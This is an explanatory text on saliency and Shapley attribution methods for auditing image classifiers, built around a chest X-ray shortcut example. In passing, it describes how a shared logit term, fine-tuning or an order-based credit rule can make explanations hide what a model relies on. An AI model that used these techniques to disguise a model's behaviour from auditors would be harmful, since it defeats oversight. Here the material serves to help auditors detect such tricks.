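The gradient of a model's output S with respect to an input x_i is the rate at which S changes when x_i alone changes by an infinitesimal amount. If a pixel has a gradient of 0.4, brightening it by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.004. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) displayed these gradients for image classifiers as pictures they called saliency maps. Many maps show only the size of the gradient and drop its sign, so a reader can't tell whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output.

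A feature's gradient measures how sensitive the score is to that feature, not how much the feature contributes to it. For the linear score S = 3x_1 − 2x_2, the gradients are 3 and −2 for every input, even when x_1 is 0 and contributes nothing.

Gradient times input is the simplest attempt to measure contributions:

score_i = x_i × ∂S/∂x_i

For the linear score at x = (0, 4), this gives 0 and −8, which add up to the output. The scores also add up to the output in ReLU networks without additive constants. A ReLU passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling the input to such a network doubles its output. Most working networks have additive constants, and then the scores need not add up to anything meaningful.

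### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Suppose an X-ray can carry two hospital markers, and either one is enough to push a model's output to its maximum of 1. Let x_1 and x_2 be 1 when the markers are present and 0 when they are absent. The model is

f = min(1, x_1 + x_2)

Suppose a model adds two markers, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and caps the output at 1. With both markers present, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. A slight change to either marker doesn't change the output, so both gradients are 0, and so are both scores for gradient times input. Yet without the markers the output would be 0. Researchers call this saturation. The gradient is correct about small changes, but an auditor who read it as a measure of importance would clear a model that relies only on the markers.

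Removing one marker at a time fails here too, because f(0, 1) is still 1. Redundant markers like these are plausible in practice, since Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method starts from a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the gradients along the way:

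IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), the two markers follow the path (α, α), and their sum is 2α. Until α reaches 0.5, the gradient with respect to each marker is 1. After that, the cap applies and the gradient is 0. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and since each marker moved from 0 to 1, each gets a score of 0.5.

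The two scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This property, called completeness, holds for every differentiable model. Sarpong and Commey give the proof. In each small step along the path, the output changes by the sum of each feature's gradient times that feature's movement. Adding up each feature's terms along the path gives its score, so the scores add up to the total change in the output.

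In practice, software replaces the integral with an average, usually over 20 to 300 steps. With five steps at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradients in the example are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each marker gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. An auditor can use such a gap as a warning that the calculation needs more steps.

A correct total does not settle how to divide it, because the scores depend on the baseline:

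| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of marker 1 | Score of marker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows explain the same prediction and satisfy completeness. In the last row, the output at the baseline is already 1, so there is no difference to divide among the inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image as the baseline for pictures and a vector of zeros for words, and notes that most networks have a baseline at which the prediction is close to zero. With such a baseline, the scores add up to nearly the whole prediction.

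The scores also depend on the path. If the first marker rises from 0 to 1 before the second moves, the first gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. The straight line treats the two alike and gives Integrated Gradients a game-theoretic justification as a continuous relative of the Shapley value, although impossibility results about attribution also apply to the method. But the line can pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, such as very dim X-rays, on which the model may behave erratically. Sarpong and Commey describe alternatives that replace the single baseline with an average over training examples, or the straight path with a series of less and less blurred versions of the image.

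An auditor with a specific suspicion can choose a baseline to test it, such as the same X-ray with the token painted over. Every pixel outside the token then has x_i − x′_i = 0 and scores zero, so by completeness the scores of the token's pixels sum to the difference between the two outputs. The auditor could get the same total without gradients by running the model on both images.

### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

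Gradient maps of deep networks often look like scattered dots. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites Balduzzi and colleagues (2017), who found that the gradients of deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the border to the next, so two nearly identical images can have similar outputs but very different gradients.

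In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) give an example of how little a function's values restrict its gradient. They add a tiny, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss, the error measure that training minimises. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the gradient by as much as 10.

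SmoothGrad averages the gradients of N noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad_i = (1/N) × Σ_n ∂S(x + g_n)/∂x_i

Each g_n is random noise with standard deviation σ. Sarpong and Commey show that, with enough copies, this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, which replaces each output with an average over nearby inputs. The auditor therefore gets a cleaner map, but it describes a slightly different function from the model being audited. Many versions instead average the absolute values of the gradients, and the result is not the gradient of any blurred model.

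SmoothGrad helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some copies of the input out of the flat region. For the two markers, noise with σ = 0.1 practically never brings their sum below 1, so the scores stay at 0. With σ = 0.5, the sum falls below 1 in about 8% of the noisy copies, and each marker gets a score of about 0.08. More noise would give higher scores but would also average over inputs that the model treats differently.

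Another option is to smooth the network itself. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) replaced the ReLUs in an image network with Softplus, a rounded version of the same function. The scores then predicted more accurately how the output would respond to changes in the input. Developers can build a network this way from the start, but an auditor who makes the replacement afterwards is examining an altered model.

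### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. That layer consists of channels, each a coarse grid of activations that respond to some pattern in the image. Let A^k_ij be the activation of channel k at grid position (i, j), and let Z be the number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, its average gradient, and then adds up the weighted channels at each position:

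a_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

map_ij = max(0, Σ_k a_k A^k_ij)

Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.25. At a position where their activations are 2 and 1, the map shows 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. Where the activations are 0 and 4, the sum is −1 but the map shows 0, so evidence against the class disappears. Averaging the gradients can also hide a channel's effect. If a channel raises the pneumonia score in the corner of the image and lowers it by as much elsewhere, its weight is close to zero and the map omits it. Grad-CAM is meant to show roughly where the evidence for a class lies, and because the grid often has only seven rows and seven columns, it may locate that evidence only to within a seventh of the image's width.

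Guided backpropagation is also meant to produce clearer saliency maps. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map to get finer detail than Grad-CAM gives alone.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf's attention maps use a backward method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In its basic form, each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If contributions of 4 and −1 produced a unit's value of 3, and the unit has a relevance of 3, the inputs receive 4 and −1. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 4 and −3.9 and a relevance of 1, the inputs receive 40 and −39. A common variant therefore adds a small constant to the denominator. Transformers need further rules because an attention layer multiplies values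 by weights that themselves depend on the input. One can treat the weights as constants, which sends no relevance back through queries and keys, or divide the relevance between weights and values. Because LRP follows the network's internal steps, it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that LRP and the related method DeepLIFT depend on the implementation in this way, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients do not.

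### Why predictions do not fix the gradient of a logit

The attack by Lerma and Lucas, which moved heat maps to the corner of the image without changing any probability, is a case of a general problem. Srinivas and Fleuret describe it as follows. Take a classifier with logits f_1, f_2 and so on, and add the same function g(x) to all of them. The new probabilities are

p_i = exp(f_i + g) / Σ_j exp(f_j + g) = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

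Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g) cancels, but it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit. Since g can be any differentiable function, the gradient of a single logit can be anything without the probabilities changing.

For example, let x_1 measure how cloudy the lungs look and x_2 how bright the token is. Model A has a logit of 2x_1 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy. Model B has 2x_1 + 5x_2 for pneumonia and 5x_2 for healthy. For any given patient, the two models produce the same probabilities, and neither uses the token to tell the classes apart. The gradient of the pneumonia logit is (2, 0) for model A and (2, 5) for model B, so a saliency map of model B would show the token as the most important feature.

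Other methods have the same problem when an auditor applies them to a single raw logit. If the token's brightness goes from 1 to 0, model B's pneumonia logit falls by 5 but its pneumonia probability does not change. Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LRP, occlusion and Shapley values can all reflect such a change in the logit. It does not help that Integrated Gradients gives identical scores to networks that compute the same function, because the two models compute different logits.

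Srinivas and Fleuret note that the gradient of the loss does not have this defect. For the usual classification loss, it is the gradient of the log-probability with its sign reversed:

∂ log p_i/∂x = ∂f_i/∂x − Σ_j p_j × ∂f_j/∂x

Adding g to all the logits adds g's gradient to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to one, subtracts the same amount in the second, so the two cancel. In both models, the probability of pneumonia at x_1 = 1 is 0.88, and the gradient of its log-probability is 2 − 0.88 × 2 = 0.24 for the lungs and 0 for the token.

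Saturation is a problem for this remedy too. At x_1 = 5, the probability is 0.99995 and the gradient for the lungs drops to about 0.0001. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small irregularities left over from training can easily obscure values this small. An auditor who wants to compare two particular classes can instead take the difference between their logits. The shared term cancels in this difference too, and in the example its gradient is (2, 0) for both models, however confident they are.

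Lerma and Lucas add that further training would not remove a shared term, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, so they think such terms might also arise by accident. Anyone who can alter a model in a public repository could add one deliberately, and a user who checked only the predictions would not notice.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why the gradient maps of logits usually look sensible even though logits can have any gradient. One can read the logit for a class as a measure, up to a constant, of how typical an image is of that class. Its gradient then shows which changes would make the image look more like a member of the class, but these may not involve the features the model uses to tell that class from others.

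They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained an ordinary network (78.0% accuracy), a matched network with an additional goal that made its logits match the distribution of real images (72.2%), and a network with the opposite goal (74.9%). They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the average colour and measured how much accuracy each network kept. The matched network's gradients identified unimportant pixels best, and those of the network with the opposite goal did worst. The matched network's gradients even identified unimportant pixels for the ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did.

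This supports the idea that clear gradient maps reflect a model's picture of the class, though Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why ordinary training should produce one. If they are right, a logit map that highlights the lungs may show only that lungs are typical of chest X-rays. Retraining tests in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) also suggest that the logit gradients of standard image models may fail to highlight the features that distinguish the classes.

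### The sanity checks

A convincing saliency map may reflect little more than the input image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model. They proposed two tests of whether a method's maps depend on the model at all.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. In the main version, Adebayo and colleagues started at the output and randomised one layer after another, comparing the map at each stage with the original. This removes what the network has learned, so a map that explains the learned model should change. The second test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. Their network memorised its training images, reaching more than 95% accuracy on them, but a network trained this way can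 only guess on new ones. If its map matches that of the network trained on the true labels, the map cannot be explaining the relation between images and labels.

They ran the first test on a large image network, Inception v3, and both tests on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps by eye and with several measures, including rank correlation, which shows how similarly two maps rank the pixels.

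| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the object remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still covers most of the digit |

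Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled.

The results for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the maps were compared using signed or absolute scores. With signed scores on Inception v3, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute scores, it stayed much higher, and a person could still make out the bird in the picture after several stages of randomization. Gradient times input multiplies a gradient by the input, and Integrated Gradients multiplies one by the input's difference from a baseline, so the bird can show up in either map even if the gradient is pure noise.

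Adebayo and colleagues also explained why gradient maps can trace outlines. In a network with a single convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on which units around it are active. The same units are active throughout an even area, so the gradient is constant there and changes at edges. The gradient map of such a network therefore shows an outline even without training.

If a saliency map looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, an auditor can't use it to show that the trained network relies on a token. A difference between the two maps is less informative, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

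### Replies to the sanity checks

Later work agrees that an explanation should depend on the model but disputes whether these tests measure that dependence well.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients with and without its multiplication by the input difference. Without the multiplication, the maps of an image network looked random from the third stage of randomisation, and their structural similarity to the original was about half that of the full version. On a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, the maps from both versions changed as soon as the weights did. A word enters BERT as a long vector, and the software adds up the scores of its entries, so no visible pattern from the input survives. The experiments used only about ten examples, but they support the view that the poor result on images came from the multiplication. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend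 comparing maps from both versions.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task affected the results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even an untrained network may respond to it, as a trained network should. The two networks' saliency maps can therefore agree even if the method is faithful to both.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they placed a random shape next to a digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced maps that differed clearly from those of an untrained network. Guided backpropagation had failed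 the original checks but passed these. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate one method from another once the tasks are fair, not that guided backpropagation is a good method.

Binder and colleagues started from two kinds of test that ranked saliency methods differently. In one, they covered the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 images with blurred patches, one after another, and recorded how fast the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP found influential regions much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the tests with random weights, guided backpropagation had done worse than all three of those methods.

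They traced part of the contradiction to noise. The structural similarity index, a common measure in these tests, is low when two maps are uncorrelated pixel by pixel. A method that returned new random dots each time would therefore get close to the best possible score while explaining nothing. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

Randomising a network from the top also leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. If one group of inputs to a unit is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of letting the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from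 the stronger. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its logits still correlated with the original ones, and the explanation barely changed, which was correct because the model had barely changed either.

They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also concede that covering parts of an image is an imperfect standard, since it produces unnatural images and the results depend on what the parts are covered with.

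*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes to the randomisation test. One, the smooth version, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomises the network from the bottom up. On two image networks, this made maps from gradient methods appear considerably more similar before and after randomisation, but barely affected guided backpropagation and one variant of LRP. The similarity gap between the best and worst methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the other. Noise therefore explains some of the original ranking, but on these figures most of the gap remains.

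The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It measures how complex a map is, using the entropy of its scores (how evenly they spread over a range of values), and calculates how much the complexity rises, as a proportion, when all the weights are random:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

A random network should have less to explain, so its maps should be more disordered than those of the trained network. When the test measures this increase in disorder, maps of uncorrelated dots no longer score well automatically, because they are about as disordered before the network is randomized as after. The test assumes that a faithful map of a random network is more complex than one of a trained network.

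Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, found that how sensitive saliency maps are to a model's weights can depend more on the model than on the saliency method. They applied guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each to three object detectors, and rated by eye how much the maps changed when the weights were randomized. All four methods scored 7 on one detector and 5 on another. On the third, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1, both with and without smoothing. The detector with the highest scores has no ReLUs, which are what guided backpropagation modifies, so on that detector the method is the same as the plain gradient. The ratings cover 15 images and rely on the researchers' own judgement. Still, auditors should be wary of assuming that a method that passed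 on one architecture will pass on another.

Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new image transformer and randomises its layers from the deepest to the shallowest, comparing maps by absolute rank correlation. The similarity was low, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. By Binder and colleagues' argument, low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

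### Where gradients are useful

The plain gradient measures exactly how sensitive a model's output is to a very small change in an input. Suppose a model takes a patient's blood pressure as one of its inputs, and the gradient of the predicted risk with respect to blood pressure is 0.002 per unit. If the cuff reads 3 units too high, the predicted risk is too high by about 0.006. This calculation needs no baseline or removal rule, and no other method would give a better answer as long as the output is close to linear over that range. The same approach works for other measurement errors and small disturbances, such as slight differences in brightness between scanners.

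Gradients also take little compute. One backward pass scores every pixel at once, while covering the pixels one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, or 50,176 runs for a 224 by 224 image. Integrated Gradients with 300 steps takes 300 backward passes, however many pixels the image has. An auditor with thousands of X-rays can therefore compute maps for all of them and look for places, such as a corner, that repeatedly score highly.

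An auditor can also use gradient saliency to compare any differentiable models. With the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the comparison has a clear meaning if it uses the same features, baseline and output, and if that output is a log-probability or a difference between logits. A low score isn't enough to rule out a token's influence, because under saturation, masking the token together with any other marker that might take its place may still change the output.

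## Shapley values: dividing a prediction among inputs by removing them

Covering hospital markers one at a time does not reveal their influence when each is enough on its own to produce the prediction. An auditor can instead cover them in every possible combination and record the output each time. Shapley values turn those outputs into one score per feature. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In a model audit, the features correspond to the members and the prediction to the earnings.

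### From a model to a value function

The auditor first has to choose what counts as a feature, which output to explain, what baseline to compare it with, and how to remove a feature. For the pneumonia classifier, suppose there are two features, the corner of the X-ray that contains the token and the rest of the image, including the lungs. The output is the probability of pneumonia, and the baseline is an average of many X-rays. The auditor removes a feature by replacing it with the same area of the average image.

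These choices define a value function v. For any set S of features, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S are present and the others are missing. Suppose the classifier gives these outputs:

| Features present | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Rest of the image only | 0.30 |
| Corner only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If the auditor adds the corner first, the output rises by 0.40, from 0.10 to 0.50. If the auditor adds it after the rest of the image, the output rises by 0.50, from 0.30 to 0.80. The corner's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.45. The rest of the image adds 0.20 or 0.30, depending on the order, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the full prediction and the output with nothing present.

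With n features there are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Many of these orders place the same set of features before feature i, so the usual formula groups them:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, that share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one feature, and 1/3 for the set with both other features. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S.

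Occlusion measures a feature's effect only when all the other features are present. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) shows that, with n features, this case has a weight of 1/n in the Shapley value, and smaller sets of features account for the rest. For the two redundant markers with output min(1, x_1 + x_2), occlusion gives each marker 0. In the Shapley calculation, the marker added first raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each marker gets 1/2 when averaged over the two orders.

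The scores depend on the model only through the value function. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), van Batenburg gives the example of an image cut into four quarters, each either visible or black. The Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs for the 16 possible versions of the image.

### What the four axioms guarantee

Shapley values satisfy four axioms, which are conditions that a fair division should meet.

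Shapley values, like Integrated Gradients, satisfy *completeness*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output with all features and its output with none. If that difference is 0.70 and the corner scores 0.45, the other features account for 0.25 in total.

*Symmetry* means that two features get the same score if they have the same effect on every set of other features. An auditor needs this to be sure that a marker's score does not depend on its name or its position in a list.

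The *null player* axiom gives a score of 0 to any feature that never changes the value function, so a nonzero score shows that the feature changed the output for at least one combination of features. A feature can also affect the output and still score 0, if its increases in some combinations cancel its decreases in others.

*Additivity* means that if one value function is the sum of two others, each input's score under it is the sum of that input's scores under the other two. So if a system averages the probabilities of five networks, an auditor can explain each network separately and average the scores.

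Together, the axioms allow only one set of scores for a given value function. After subtracting the output for the empty set, one can write any value function as a sum of simple functions, each of which equals a constant c when all members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. In a simple function, features outside the group change nothing, so they score 0. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry and completeness they share c equally. By additivity, a feature's score for the whole function is the sum of its scores for the simple ones. For the two redundant markers, the value function is the sum of three simple functions, which equal 1 when marker 1 is present, 1 when marker 2 is present, and −1 when both are present. Marker 1 scores 1 in the first, 0 in the second and −1/2 in the third, for a total of 1/2.

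Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, said that symmetry followed from their other axioms. Van Batenburg proves that it does not, as do Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their counterexample is a rule that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it causes. This rule satisfies the other axioms, but if a model multiplies three features and all are present, the last one added gets all the credit. In an audit, someone could use such a rule to hide a redundant marker by adding it last, where it would change nothing and so get no credit.

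### The axioms do not choose the removal rule

The three-token attention layer shows how much the removal rule can matter. Its weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its values are 0, 3 and −1, and its output is 0.5.

Suppose the auditor removes a token by setting its value to zero and leaves all the weights unchanged. Each token then adds its weight times its value, whichever tokens are already present. Its average contribution over all orders is the same product, so the Shapley values are 0, 0.6 and −0.1.

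Suppose instead that the auditor masks the token, so the softmax divides all the weight among the remaining tokens. With only the second token present, its weight is 1 and the output is 3. Adding the first token changes the weights to 7/9 and 2/9, and the output falls to 0.67. With no tokens, the softmax has nothing to weight, so the auditor has to assign an output, here 0. The table gives the change in output that each token causes for each order of adding the tokens.

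| Order of adding tokens | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.13 |
| 2, 1, 3 | −2.33 | 3 | −0.17 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −1.17 | 3 | −1.33 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | −1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1.17 | 2.67 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.63 | 1.76 | −0.63 |

The first token, whose value is 0, now has a large negative score because it takes attention away from the second. The first and third tokens score the same by coincidence, since their effects differ in most orders. The scores also depend on the output the auditor assigns to the empty input. Choosing 0.3 instead of 0 would lower every score by 0.1.

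Both sets of scores add up to 0.5 and satisfy all four axioms. The axioms determine the scores once there is a value function, but they don't determine which value function to use. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness result loses its meaning for this reason, because researchers use many different value functions and call all the results Shapley values. Here, zeroing the value measures what the token's content adds while the other tokens keep their shares of attention, and masking measures what changes when the layer does not receive the token at all. Auditors may want to know either, so they need to report which they measured.

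The choice of how to remove an input also comes up in working transformers. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, removed random patches from images in several ways and compared the predictions with those for the full image. The methods included masking before the softmax, which rescales the remaining attention weights; masking after it, which does not; setting patches to zero; and replacing them with patches from other images. Most methods changed the predictions little when fewer than a quarter of the patches were missing. With more missing, the predictions moved away from the originals.

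That is a particular problem for Shapley values. A patch is equally likely to come at any position in a random order, so about three quarters of the changes the formula averages come from images missing more than a quarter of their patches.

Covert, Kim and Lee fine-tuned a copy of the model to reproduce the original's full-image predictions from partial images. Copies fine-tuned with masked or zeroed patches did about equally well, and better than every patch-removal rule without fine-tuning. But the scores then explain the copy's predictions rather than the original's, and fine-tuning the original classifier requires access to its weights.

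### Correlated features and unrealistic inputs

The removal rule also matters when features vary together, as hospital, scanner and image brightness do. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common value functions. One replaces the missing features with fixed values from a single baseline. Interventional removal, also called marginal removal, draws the missing features at random from the data, regardless of the features that are present, and averages the outputs. Conditional removal draws them only from cases that match the features that are present. Interventional and conditional removal agree when the features are independent but can differ otherwise.

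Suppose a table of patient records has a scanner column and a hospital column. Both contain 0 or 1 equally often, and they always match because each hospital has one type of scanner. The model's output is simply the number in the scanner column. For a patient with 1 in both columns, the value functions are:

| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
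| Scanner only | 1 | 1 |
| Hospital only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Interventional removal gives the scanner 0.5 and the hospital 0. Conditional removal gives each 0.25, even though the model never uses the hospital column. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use an example with these numbers in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for interventional removal. The hospital's score under conditional removal is consistent with the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function and not to the model. Knowing the hospital reveals the scanner and raises the value from 0.5 to 1, so the hospital is not a null player.

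Their main argument is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, one should therefore set it and leave the others at their usual distribution, as interventional removal does. They also tested linear models, taking the correct score to be the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. Interventional scores came closer to this than conditional ones. But anyone who prefers conditional removal would reject that standard, because it already assumes that correlations between features should not count.

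Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue the opposite. Suppose a model uses a person's sex, which can also be worked out from the other columns. A developer can then rewrite the model to reconstruct sex from those columns and ignore the sex column. The predictions stay the same, but the interventional score for sex drops to 0.

They tried a version of this on census data, training a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and then fine-tuning it with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its interventional score for sex, averaged over the dataset, was 0, while the conditional scores were similar for the two networks.

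The two sides are answering different questions. An interventional score of 0 is correct if the auditor wants to know whether the network uses the sex column, but it would be misleading if the auditor wanted to know whether predictions still carry information about sex. A conditional score can reveal that, but it can't show whether the model reconstructs sex or merely uses something correlated with it.

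Another drawback of conditional scores for comparing models is that they are the same for any two models that agree on the data distribution. Frye and colleagues note this property and count it as an advantage, since such models behave alike. But if one pneumonia classifier relies on the token and another on the lungs, and they agree on every patient at the training hospitals, conditional scores based on those patients will be the same for both.

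The main weakness of interventional removal is that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that do not occur in the data. It can pair a four-year-old's age with a weight of 90 kilograms, or put the corner of one hospital's X-ray on an image from another. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may mean little. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels "dog". If removal means blacking out pixels, the scores for a picture of a dog will partly reflect this tendency.

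Frye and colleagues measured the problem on artificial data with 20 features. In normal cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every case correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. Interventional scores failed to do this for about a quarter of the outliers with very little noise and for two thirds with the most noise, because mixing features from different cases created new outliers. Conditional scores failed far less often. This is a demanding test for interventional removal, because the detector's whole purpose was to detect unusual combinations.

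The test also favored conditional removal, because Frye and colleagues knew the distribution that had generated the data. Auditors usually have to estimate it. Sundararajan and Najmi show how estimating it from exactly matching cases can go wrong. Suppose every patient has a slightly different blood pressure, weight and cholesterol level. Once any one of these is present, the only matching case is the patient in question, and the value function equals the full prediction. The first feature in an order therefore gets all the credit, and because each feature comes first equally often, they all have the same average. In a diabetes dataset, adding a tiny amount of noise made all ten features score the same. Averaging over similar patients avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

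Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict loan defaults and let each applicant "fix" the highest-ranked features by setting them to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional rankings. That result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the effect of setting it to its average. Still, it confirms that interventional scores suit people who want to know what would change the model's decision.

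Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients as an example of a task in which the data matter more than the model. They simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of the genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes that the model did not use. A biologist would want those genes credited, but an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model uses them. Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model is better for most explanations.

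In the X-ray audit, the two rules would treat the token differently. Interventional removal replaces the corner with corners from other images, some of which contain another hospital's marker, so the token's score measures its effect compared with a mixture of hospitals. Conditional removal fills in the corner to match the rest of the picture. Zech and colleagues found about 36 regions that identify the hospital. If each identified it perfectly and the prediction depended only on the hospital, symmetry under this rule would give each region about a thirty-sixth of the effect. No region would stand out, even though the shortcut determined the prediction. An auditor could avoid this by treating all the regions that reveal the hospital as one feature, but would need to know which regions those are.

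Neither rule shows what score the patient would have received at another hospital. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a value function that accounts for causal relationships between features, but the auditor has to supply the causal knowledge.

The name SHAP is used for more than one removal rule. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal, but their software approximated it with interventional removal because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think interventional removal is the right choice and that attempts to improve on the approximation are mistaken, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. An audit report therefore needs to name the removal rule and the data used to apply it.

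### Architecture-agnostic and game-theoretic are different properties

People often recommend Shapley values for audits because they work on any model and are based on game theory. Many methods have only one of these properties.

| | Needs only queries | Needs the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| **No basis in Shapley's axioms** | Occlusion, LIME, RISE | Attention maps, plain gradient, Grad-CAM |
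| **Basis in Shapley's axioms** | Shapley values from removal, including estimates such as KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP, TreeSHAP |

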